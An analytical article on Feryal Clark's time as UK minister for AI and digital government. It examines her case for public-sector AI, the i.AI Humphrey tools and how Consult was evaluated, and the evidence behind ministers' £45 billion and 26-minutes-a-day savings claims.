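# Feryal Clark on AI adoption across the UK public sector

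## Clark's office and her case for AI in government

Feryal Clark is the Labour MP for Enfield North in London. She was Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government, a junior ministerial post, from 7 July 2024 to 7 September 2025. She served in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. As minister, she argued that artificial intelligence could reduce the load on public services that were short of money and staff time, and that people would come to trust it if government was open about where it used it.

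Clark's brief was wide for a junior post. The government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists AI opportunities, AI regulation, AI transparency and ethics, cybersecurity, digital identity and digital public services. It also lists the Intellectual Property Office and the AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Clark was therefore responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. She told the Commons in May 2025 that she also chaired a group of AI ministers from every department (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

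In July 2024 the new Labour government moved three digital teams to Clark's department, DSIT, from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, UKAuthority reported. The teams were the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), whose engineers built the Humphrey tools. An enlarged GDS took in the other teams in January 2025. Clark explained the need for this "digital centre" in a letter to a Commons committee on 3 March, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under Secretary of State* (2025). She wrote that government had "a fragmented technology landscape where data is siloed" and too few skilled people to fix it.

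Also in January 2025, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for AI across the economy and the state. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for ministers, and its fifty recommendations ranged from new computing capacity to the use of AI in public services. Government Transformation's *DSIT overhauls ministerial team with new digital-focused appointments* lists the plan among the initiatives that Clark led, though her share in it as a junior minister is hard to separate from that of Kyle or the prime minister, Keir Starmer.

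Much of the AI that government now wants its staff to use runs on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. This training lets them draft, summarise and answer questions. They also hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Someone has to check the output, which reduces the time the tool saves.

### The argument

Clark set out the core of her case in November 2024, at the launch of a report on AI and automation from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. ServiceNow, a software company that sells automation, sponsored the report. Horton (2024) reported her remarks in *Minister Feryal Clark impatient to get AI working in government*.

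Clark began by arguing that government had to work differently "in the absence of huge amounts of investment in public services". She said that any social worker, doctor or police officer would like to have back the time they spend on repetitive tasks, and that AI could free that time for work that needs a person. Government should therefore use the technology as well as promote it, she argued, describing it as "a customer as well". She added that ministers wanted Britain to be among the best places to start and grow an AI company.

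Few people in British politics would dispute that money is short. Whether AI can take over a given task is a factual question, and the answer differs from tool to tool. Clark also spoke as if saving time would lead to better service, which is the weakest step in her argument. A social worker who spends an hour less on notes can spend it with a family only if the employer keeps the same number of social workers and gives them no extra paperwork.

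Clark's two reasons for government to be a "customer" for AI, better services and a stronger British industry, can conflict. Wanting to support the industry gives government a reason to keep a tool that saves no time, which it would drop if it cared only about the service.

Clark had studied biomedical science and bioinformatics and worked in NHS pathology for six years, but in interviews she drew on her time in local government to make her case for AI. She had been deputy mayor of Hackney, in east London, and held the council's health and social care portfolio. "I spent 15 years in local government," she said in January 2025 in PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios*, adding that almost everyone has some contact with a council. In an August interview for Entrepreneur UK, *There is a Real Opportunity Now* (Cullen, 2025), she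 recalled colleagues working through years of budget cuts.

Clark's examples came from care and health. She told Cullen that social workers spend "three or four hours typing notes" and could dictate to an AI tool instead. Hospitals in Devon were using AI to work out which stroke patients could receive treatment to break down blood clots. In Sutton, in south London, the council had placed sensors on fridges, kettles and doors in vulnerable residents' homes. An algorithm from The Access Group, a software firm, detects changes such as missed meals or a door left open too long so that care staff can follow up. Clark told PublicTechnology that this "could be rolled out across the country".

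Only the social workers' notes fit the argument she had made in November, because there a machine takes over a dull task and the person who did it gets the time back. The stroke example concerns a better medical decision, whether or not it saves a doctor any time. Sutton's sensors do something that nobody was doing before, since no council could afford to have a carer watch a kettle all day, and they may well create work, because someone has to respond to each alert. Both may be good uses of AI, but proof that dictation saves time would not show that they are. That would take evidence on patients' recoveries in Devon, and on false alarms and missed emergencies in Sutton.

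Clark was open about wanting speed, telling the November audience, "I'm really impatient." In January she spoke of "huge excitement across government". Some of that excitement was prompted by instructions from the prime minister's office. A Labour source told Crowther (2025), in *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, that the office told cabinet ministers to go "all in" on AI in their departments when the Action Plan came out. One junior minister told Crowther that there were worries in "all departments" about unintended consequences.

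Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to haste, saying that nobody in the public sector had an overview of which kinds of AI were being tried, where, and with what effect. Antonio Weiss, a former Labour technology adviser, replied in the same article that there was already enough evidence of benefit, and that waiting for more could waste a large opportunity. Weiss's answer is reasonable for a cheap tool that a council can quickly switch off, but less so for a system that helps decide who gets care.

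### Support or replacement

Clark said repeatedly that AI would not take public servants' jobs. In November 2024 she said it would help "not by replacing people, but by saving them time". In August 2025 she asked Cullen's readers to see it "not as a replacement, but as support for the workforce". She also said that many of today's jobs did not exist forty years ago, and that the same would be true forty years from now.

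Other ministers were planning a smaller civil service. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, announced that departments would cut their administrative costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and told interviewers she was confident she could cut 10,000 civil service posts. Earlier that month Starmer had said that nobody should spend time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard.

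Clark talked mostly about doctors, social workers and police officers, while Reeves wanted savings in the back office, so strictly they did not contradict each other. But the argument for AI also covered civil servants, and Clark was not in a position to make the promise to them, because the Treasury has a large say in how many people a department employs, whatever the tools can do. If AI saves a team a tenth of its hours, the team can do more work or the department can leave a tenth of its posts empty. A government short of money has an obvious reason to leave the posts empty.

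Oliver Dowden, the Conservative deputy prime minister, had been more candid about this a year earlier. In *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, delivered at Imperial College and published on 29 February 2024, he promised that the aim was not to replace "real people with robots". He also presented rapid adoption as the only route to the savings needed for "a smaller state", and spoke of "a leaner public sector".

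Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, has also changed the tone. In June 2026 Narayan said that concerns about AI and jobs were justified, according to Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* (2026). The next month, in a post quoted in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Narayan wrote that the risks were real and that it was right for the public to share "those worries, for jobs, for the pace of change". Narayan was referring to the whole economy, not only the public sector, but Clark made no similar concession in her interviews.

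### The "doomsday scenarios"

Clark regularly contrasted her approach with that of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. She told PublicTechnology in January 2025 that the Conservatives had focused for "far too long" on doomsday scenarios at the expense of AI's opportunities. In March, she said in UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* that newspaper front pages had carried "the scariest stuff" and that the public had heard too little about real uses.

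The Conservatives' record contradicts the January version. They launched i.AI in November 2023, the month Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety. By the time of Dowden's speech, the team had 30 people and ten pilot projects, including a search for fraud and error in pharmacies, a tool to summarise responses to government consultations, and algorithms to help move asylum seekers out of hotels. Dowden announced that the team would grow to 70 people. The Treasury had agreed to fund departments' AI projects only if they worked with i.AI, and each department had named a minister for AI. Dowden called the technology a potential "silver bullet", a stronger claim than any Clark made in these interviews.

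Labour inherited a public sector AI programme and enlarged it. In January 2025 Clark suggested that councils could copy GOV.UK Chat, the government's experimental chatbot for questions from businesses. Dowden had announced plans for a GOV.UK chatbot eleven months earlier, before Labour took office.

The charge is fairer as a complaint about publicity, since a summit on catastrophic risk makes headlines, unlike a pharmacy fraud pilot. A poll by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos, which Crowther cites, found in September 2025 that 39% of British adults saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity. The poll cannot show whether the headlines or something else caused this unease, but it remained after Labour had spent fourteen months talking about opportunity instead.

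Clark credited the Conservatives with founding the AI Safety Institute, but immediately qualified this, telling UKTN that they had highlighted only hypothetical outcomes of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Her government nevertheless kept the institute, which was part of her brief, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Narayan has since made a similar complaint. On 1 October 2026 PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported Narayan's call for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Narayan criticised Westminster in general and warned against both extremes, whereas Clark had blamed the other party and warned against only one.

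### The promised legislation

Clark was impatient with talk of doom, but she told Cullen in August 2025 that the government was "in the process of developing legislation" to prepare the country for AI security risks. She said the government also wanted the law to encourage innovation and investment. She thought the existing system, in which each sector's regulators apply their own rules, was sound, and mentioned a new office set up to help new technologies reach the market faster.

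She left the government a month later. In October 2025 Crowther wrote that campaigners expected the AI Bill the following year, and that insiders thought it would cover only the most extreme risks. In May 2026 an MP asked Narayan what the government would do to move beyond voluntary commitments from AI companies. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), cited existing regulation of AI at the point of use and powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Those powers are law about AI, but illegal content is a much narrower subject than the one Clark had described.

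By 23 September 2026 the position had hardly changed. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was still examining how its regulatory framework should respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which suggests the minister had no bill ready.

### Who holds the brief now

Starmer's reshuffle of September 2025 split Clark's job between two ministers. Narayan became Minister for AI and Online Safety. *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)* lists AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute and the Intellectual Property Office among the role's duties. Ian Murray, a more senior minister who split his time between DSIT and the culture department, took over digital government, which covers public sector reform, digital ID, digital products and data policy, according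 to *The Rt Hon Ian Murray MP*. Neither list includes AI transparency and ethics, which was a separate item in Clark's brief.

The second, larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT within days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and AI adoption in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. GDS and digital identity policy went to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) under Lisa Nandy. Burnham had by then scrapped the digital ID scheme itself, Ball reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026).

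Narayan is now responsible for public sector adoption, the part of Clark's brief that matters most for her argument. *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists it among the duties of the new Minister for Artificial Intelligence, who works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Narayan also leads an AI Taskforce, which Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs. The post carries a right to attend Cabinet, which Clark never had, but not a secretary of state's control over a department's money, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* points out.

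By October 2026, Murray's title had changed to Minister for Creative Industries, Media and Online Safety. The new title appears in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), in which culture committee chair Caroline Dinenage asks which minister is now responsible for AI and copyright. When Clark was in office, one minister's responsibilities included both the Intellectual Property Office and the Copyright Tribunal.

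The important move for the AI tools themselves is i.AI's. Ball reports that Tom Loosemore, one of the founders of GDS, said the incubator would go to DCMS. In 2024 Labour had put the engineers and the minister for AI in the same department. Two years later the engineers work for Nandy at DCMS, while the minister who has to persuade departments to adopt AI works in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

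## The Humphrey tools: how they work and how they were tested

i.AI was a small team for the job that ministers gave it. In September 2024, ten months after its launch and two months after its move to DSIT, Clark said in a written answer, a minister's published reply to an MP's question, that it had 43 of a planned 70 staff. By July 2026 it had about 60, according to the Incubator for AI's *About us* page, and had hired most of them from outside the civil service.

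In January 2025 DSIT grouped five of the team's tools under the name Humphrey. Consult sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. Redbox was a chatbot that could summarise the documents officials gave it, answer questions about them and draft briefings. Minute turns the recording of a meeting into a transcript and a summary in whatever format the official needs, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*.

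The Incubator for AI's *Building better government* page describes two search tools, Lex and Parlex. Lex takes a question in plain English and finds the relevant law among 63,000 court cases and 1.5 million sections of legislation dating back to 1267. Parlex searches debates, parliamentary questions and committee hearings, so an official preparing a bill can find out what MPs have already said about the subject.

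Most of the published evidence is about Consult. By June 2026, the Incubator for AI's publications page, *Insights*, listed four evaluations of Consult and none of the other Humphrey tools.

### How Consult sorts responses

Officials who analyse a consultation by hand read a sample of responses, draw up a list of themes, then read everything and note which themes each response raises. Consult follows much the same procedure, with a language model doing most of the reading. DSIT set out the model's part in a transparency record of May 2025, and i.AI's evaluations describe what officials do:

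1. The model expands the consultation question with background, so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It goes through the answers in batches, grouped by that label, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges duplicates and rewords the themes in neutral language.
5. Officials read the list with some example answers, and merge, split, add or rename themes.
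6. The model goes back to every answer and picks the themes that apply.
7. Officials look at answers next to the themes that Consult has ticked, and correct the ticks.

A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

This design limits the harm from hallucination. In the sixth step the model chooses from a list of themes that officials have approved, so it has little room to make up a fact as a chatbot might. It can still assign the wrong theme or miss one, and a view that is not on the list will probably be left out of the count unless a person notices.

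### The F1 score

i.AI measures how well Consult's ticks match a person's with the F1 score, which runs from 0 (no themes in common) to 1 (identical). The score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the person also chose, and recall is the share of the person's themes that Consult found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose someone writes that cosmetic clinics should train their staff and turn away under-18s. An official ticks "training" and "age limits", but Consult ticks only "training". Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. If Consult had also ticked "cost", which the writer never mentioned, precision and F1 would both drop to 0.5. i.AI scores each answer this way and averages the results.

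The calculation counts the person's choice of themes as correct, but two careful readers often choose different themes. A score for Consult therefore means little without a score comparing two people doing the same work.

### The Scottish test

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew about 2,000 responses to six open questions. Four Scottish officials worked on the list of themes, and six shared the checking, reading every response between them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), i.AI's own report on the test, reports an F1 score of 0.76. Officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. Together, these figures imply an average score of about 0.4 on the answers they changed, which is worse than in the example above, where Consult found one theme, missed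 one and added a wrong one.

Makinson and colleagues argued that these differences hardly mattered, because policymakers care about which themes rank highest, and the rankings were nearly identical. This is mostly right, since on average a theme moved by about one place or less. But in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places, and on the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes swapped. Consult counted 318 answers for one and 277 for the other, while officials counted 250 and 329.

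Consult also often failed to apply the label "Other" to reasons that were not on its list. It used the label 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given", which it had applied to people who had given an unlisted reason.

The officials caused some of this themselves, because they sometimes used "Other" when they had overlooked a theme or wanted to mark an answer as negative. Looking back, they thought Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes and that they should have changed less. They found agreeing the list exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. Checking the ticks was much easier, at a median of 23 seconds an answer, and one official said the tool had "saved us a heck of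 a lot of time".

The officials did not want to check every answer again, but they were uneasy about having no human checks at all. In *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), DSIT announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without a manual review of every response. That makes the weakness with "Other" more serious, because it came to light in Scotland through a full reading of the responses.

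### The water review

The next test was much larger. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales for the government, asked the public for evidence in early 2025 and received more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* (2025). DSIT said the tool had helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

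At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, 22 hours would be enough to check only about 3,400 of the 50,000 responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) confirmed in its summary of responses that the evaluation used a sample.

According to the same summary, 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through campaigns by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, and only 1,605 came through the official online form. Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses, did not follow the official questionnaire, so the commission considered them separately. Its policy experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. This was sensible, but it means the test provides little evidence of how Consult would handle such submissions.

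i.AI compared Consult with two groups of reviewers this time. Its F1 scores were 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. DSIT gave more prominence to another pair of figures: Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, and the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

The 83% and the 55% are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. If one group ticks "leaks" and the other ticks "bills", the groups count as disagreeing, but Consult counts as agreeing if it picks either.

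The Incubator for AI's list of publications has figures for a fairer comparison. According to the list, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. Those are probably the results for the two groups. If so, Consult's themes matched one group's 64% of the time and the other's 69%, while the two groups matched each other 55% of the time. Consult's match rate would still be higher, but by 9 to 14 points instead of 28.

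### What the reviewers could see

Even the fairer comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its answers before giving their own. A busy reviewer may accept a plausible answer that they would not have chosen unprompted. Consult would also tend to beat the human benchmark even if every correction were justified. When two people separately correct the same draft, each person's version is usually closer to the draft than to the other person's, because it differs from the draft by one set of corrections and from the other version by two.

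The same problem affects i.AI's biggest test, on the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to change health and disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, and two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The scores also come from different phases of the test. Pairs of reviewers worked in the first phase and single reviewers in the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes.

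Answers submitted through a campaign website show how much this can matter. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86. Part of the increase may come from better themes, and part may come from reviewers being more willing to accept what they saw, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

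Consult did about equally well on answers from people with and without a disability, scoring 0.819 and 0.815. Reviewers marked only 4.5% of answers as fitting none of the themes, whereas officials in Scotland had added "Other" to 14%. i.AI therefore seems to have become better at drawing up the list of themes.

Consult's least favourable result came from an early test in which people seem to have worked without seeing its output. In November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct themes. DSIT reported that Consult matched the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. Consult took three minutes, while people took six hours. The advisers made procedural slips, such as skipping an answer, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

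i.AI has changed Consult since then, so the result may be out of date. Repeating the test on the current version, with reviewers who cannot see its answers, would show whether it is.

DSIT's claim that Consult is "at least as accurate and reliable as humans" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The tests show that officials who see Consult's sorting accept most of it, and that their corrections seldom change the overall ranking much. That may be good enough for many consultations. But when DSIT used the same software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, the team found the themes faster but still had to read every response to write its report, according to the Incubator for AI.

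i.AI also asked the public. With Nesta, an innovation charity, it ran 18 discussion sessions with 144 people, who strongly supported Consult and welcomed the human oversight built into it. Their support is good evidence for Clark's view that openness can earn trust, but it was for a tool with people checking its work, and may not carry over if officials check much less.

### Reliance on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

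i.AI writes the software for Humphrey, but the language models come from large American companies. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Consult, Lex and Parlex ran on OpenAI's GPT models. Redbox used GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained and campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work, had obtained the list through a freedom of information request.

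DSIT had already made this public for Consult a month earlier, when it named GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, in its transparency record. But the same record lists "No" under "external supplier involvement". That may be accurate if the question is who built the tool, but someone who read only that line would conclude that no outside company was involved. The department also said that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see the consultation data or train models on it.

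Newton-Rex objected that government could not regulate these companies properly while building their models into its own work, that the companies had trained the models on creative work without paying for it, and that language models make many mistakes, so government should keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and civil liberties campaigner, urged caution and recalled Horizon, the faulty Post Office computer system that led to wrongful convictions of people who ran post offices.

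DSIT replied that it could use AI and still regulate it, and said that the NHS similarly buys medicines and "robustly regulates them". The comparison is poor because the NHS buys medicines but a separate agency licenses them, whereas DSIT was doing both jobs and Clark's own brief included both. The reply did not address copyright.

The way the government pays for AI is a better defence. The Guardian found that it had no overarching deal with the AI companies and paid for what it used through existing cloud contracts, so it could change models when a better or cheaper one appeared. The sums are also small. Officials put the cost of the Scottish analysis at under £50, and of using Minute for a one-hour meeting at under 50p. These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who build the tools and the people who check the results. In the water review, the 22 hours of checking must have cost more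 than the £240 of computing.

The proposal for a record of mistakes is the most practical of the three objections, and DSIT did not address it in its reply. Whitehall sources pointed to published evaluations, but those cover tests, not everyday use. Keeping a record for Consult would take little extra work, since the software already stores reviewers' corrections.

Horizon is a weak comparison for Consult, which makes no decision about any individual. It fits Minute better, because a wrong sentence in a social worker's notes can stay in a family's file for years, and other people may act on it.

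### Why work on Redbox stopped

Redbox had 5,330 users at its peak and more than 6,000 over its lifetime. DSIT announced in October 2025 that it would not develop the tool further. Technology companies had begun to offer secure assistants inside software that officials already used, often as part of existing contracts, and the department pointed to its own trial of Microsoft Copilot. i.AI's engineers moved to other projects, including tools for planning decisions and the probation service.

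The decision was reasonable, since a team of about 60 has little to gain from competing with Microsoft on a general chatbot. But it increased the dependence that Newton-Rex had complained about. Redbox could switch between three companies' models, whereas an assistant bundled with a department's office software is harder to replace.

The Department for Business and Trade had adapted Redbox's code for its own staff, and it kept its version when i.AI retired the original in December 2025. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) described how the department's version had become a set of tools for particular jobs. One checks the argument and evidence in papers for ministers, and another gathers information about companies from internal databases. Dennen and Chernbumroong concluded that the most valuable AI tools in government are not the most general ones.

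### The other tools in late 2026

Parlex and Lex have moved beyond trials. The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office began using Parlex in November 2025, and it had more than 700 active users by July 2026, according to the Incubator for AI. Lex is open to the public, and officials can connect it to an assistant such as Copilot.

Consult's rollout has been slower than ministers suggested. In May 2025 Kyle said that DSIT and other departments would be using it "very soon". By July 2026 the Incubator for AI (i.AI) had tried it on 26 live consultations, but in September i.AI told civil servants on its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* that it could not take on any more for now. It plans a wider release in 2027.

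Minute is the tool closest to Clark's favourite example, the social worker who spends hours typing notes. In May 2025, when 25 councils were trying Minute, she described Humphrey as "a suite of exciting AI tools built in my department". In DSIT's *AI experiments see "Humphrey" help townhalls cut costs and improve services* (2025), she said it would help councils speed up planning decisions and build 1.5 million homes. Faster notes of planning meetings can do very little to help meet that target. According to *Innovation and prototyping*, part of the government's digital roadmap, the trial had 400 users in 22 councils, and i.AI has since released the code for anyone to use.

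Note-taking is the task that best fits Clark's argument, but there is little evidence on it. No independent evaluation of Minute appears to exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied AI note-taking in social work more generally, interviewing 39 social workers in 17 councils (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Many said the tools saved them time, but they disagreed about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute found that councils short of money were running light pilots, and that nobody had produced independent, systematic evaluations of the different tools.

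The housing ministry, MHCLG, may improve on this. It is working with Birmingham, Haringey and three other councils to turn Minute into a new product, Local Transcribe. Housing officers will use it first, and MHCLG promises in *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) that no AI-written text will enter a case record until an officer has reviewed it. The ministry plans to measure how long officers spend on case notes before and after they get the tool, and to test the drafts continuously for accuracy and bias. It was aiming for a small first launch in late 2026, and for about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year.

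## The productivity savings: where the figures come from

Ministers usually based their case for AI in government on three large savings figures rather than on tests of a single tool such as Consult. The figures were £45 billion a year from digitising public services, 26 minutes a day for each civil servant with an AI assistant, and 75,000 working days a year from Consult. Clark gave MPs the first two in written answers in June 2025. The third came from DSIT's press releases.

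### £45 billion a year

The £45 billion figure comes from DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), which the department produced with support from the consultancy Bain & Company. The review estimated that "full potential digitisation" of the public sector would bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. This covers much more than AI, including simplifying procedures, moving paper and telephone services online, and catching fraud automatically.

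Kyle called the sum a "£45 billion jackpot" in the UK government's *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, a press release of 19 January 2025. Two days later Kyle (2025) told the Commons that failure to adopt new technology "costs the taxpayer £45 billion a year", presenting a possible future gain as an existing cost. Some of the press credited AI with the whole amount. A summary line in TechRadar's *‘Humphrey' government AI assistant looks to slash UK public sector red tape* read "Artificial intelligence will help save £45 billion in lost productivity every year." Clark (2025) was more careful, writing in *Digital Technology* of "up to £45 billion in potential annual benefits from digital transformation", although the figure in the review was "over" £45 billion.

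DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer to a peer, broke the figure down in April. Automating routine tasks would bring £36 billion, moving services online £4 billion, and reducing fraud £6 billion. That month, Clark explained the method in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials had taken an earlier analysis of central government, the NHS and the police and applied its findings to the whole public sector. This method assumes, in effect, that councils have as much routine work to automate as the bodies in the analysis.

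The £36 billion was the bottom of a range that went up to £72 billion. This probably explains why the review equated its estimate with "4-7% of public sector spend", because adding the other two items gives a range of £46 billion to £82 billion, a ratio of about four to seven. Clark's letter said that AI could cut the relevant spending by 31%, so AI evidently accounts for much of the £36 billion, but the published breakdown does not separate it from simpler procedures. She gave no date for the savings and said that the cost of achieving them needed further work.

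Laura Gilbert, a former head of i.AI, told Onwurah's committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result "a guess". Gilbert expected some easy gains, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half of investment to save 1%. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, worried that ministers had come to treat AI as the only way to save money, when better design and ordinary software could also do it.

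It is also unclear how much of the £45 billion is cashable, meaning that departments could spend less. DSIT said in April that it expected a "sizable proportion" to be. When the same peer asked for the split, the government declined to give one in a second *Electronic Government* answer (2025), which said that the estimate was meant to highlight "the value at stake". The Treasury left the estimate out of the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. Asked why in *Public Sector* (Jones, 2025), Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits and pointed instead to a target for every department to save at least 5% by 2028-29.

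The Treasury was right to leave it out. A year later, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed unsupported claims about the £45 billion as "hype", one of four barriers to digital reform. That criticism is fair for Kyle's version of the claim but somewhat harsh on Clark's.

### Old systems in the way

Most of the £36 billion depends on computer systems that government has put off replacing. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but the review found that case workers then retype the details into several older systems. An AI assistant might help them write to the applicant faster, but the retyping will stop only when someone connects or replaces those systems.

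Clark (2025), in *Government Departments*, told an MP that 28% of central government's systems counted as outdated in 2024, up from 26% the year before. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, found in March 2025 that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no funding for repairs, as the engineering institution IET reported. The committee also said that 70% of government bodies had trouble recruiting and keeping people with AI skills, and it warned about poor data. In the review's own survey, only 27% of respondents thought their data gave them a full view of what their organisation was doing.

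DSIT's officials did not dispute any of this. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that an AI strategy could not be separated from work on digital services and data. Without the right skills, purchasing and funding, she said, "You will not see systemic change." The government has since promised to raise the share of digital specialists in the civil service from 5% to 10% by 2030, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Money may be harder to find than people, since the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and NHS England were among the bodies spending 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep.

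Office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly avoid the problem, because they work with the emails, meetings and documents that an official can already access. A department can switch one on within weeks, so it is a good example of Gilbert's easy gains.

### 26 minutes a day

The Government Digital Service (GDS) gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Towards the end, it asked them to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (GDS, 2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, calculated from 7,115 replies using the middle of each band and counting the top band as 60 minutes. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour, and 17% noticed no clear saving.

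Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, wrote that AI assistants could save each civil servant an average of 26 minutes a day, or "circa two weeks annually". At that rate, someone who works 225 days a year would save 97.5 hours, or 13 days of seven and a half hours. Clark's annual figure is slightly low, since 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks. Peter Kyle called the results "so spectacular" and quoted the 13 days in a speech reported in Global Relay's *UK Secretary of State Peter Kyle sets out ambitious AI vision*.

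Lord Vallance, then science minister, announced the findings in the Lords. The matching Commons statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), described the methodology as "robust", though it disclosed the 17%. That word is too strong, because GDS did not time anyone and its report describes no comparison with staff who lacked Copilot. The bands also had no option for people Copilot had slowed down.

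Respondents were also keener than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If those inactive licence holders saved nothing, and all the others saved as much as the respondents did, the average falls to about 21 minutes. But the trial was short, Christmas interrupted it, and many users were still learning, so an experienced user might save more.

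The government soon stopped mentioning these qualifications. In December 2025, Narayan (2025) told an MP in *Public Sector* that the pilot had found tools like Copilot "save an average of 26 minutes per person per day".

### A closer look at the same tool

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, ran its own study of its 1,000 licences, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For a week in November, licence holders kept diaries of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators received 300 usable diaries.

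They then made a correction that GDS had not. If someone threw away what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official takes half an hour to make a picture that would have taken two hours by hand. On paper that saves an hour and a half, but if nobody needed a picture, it wastes half an hour. The correction made a large difference to some tasks:

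| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

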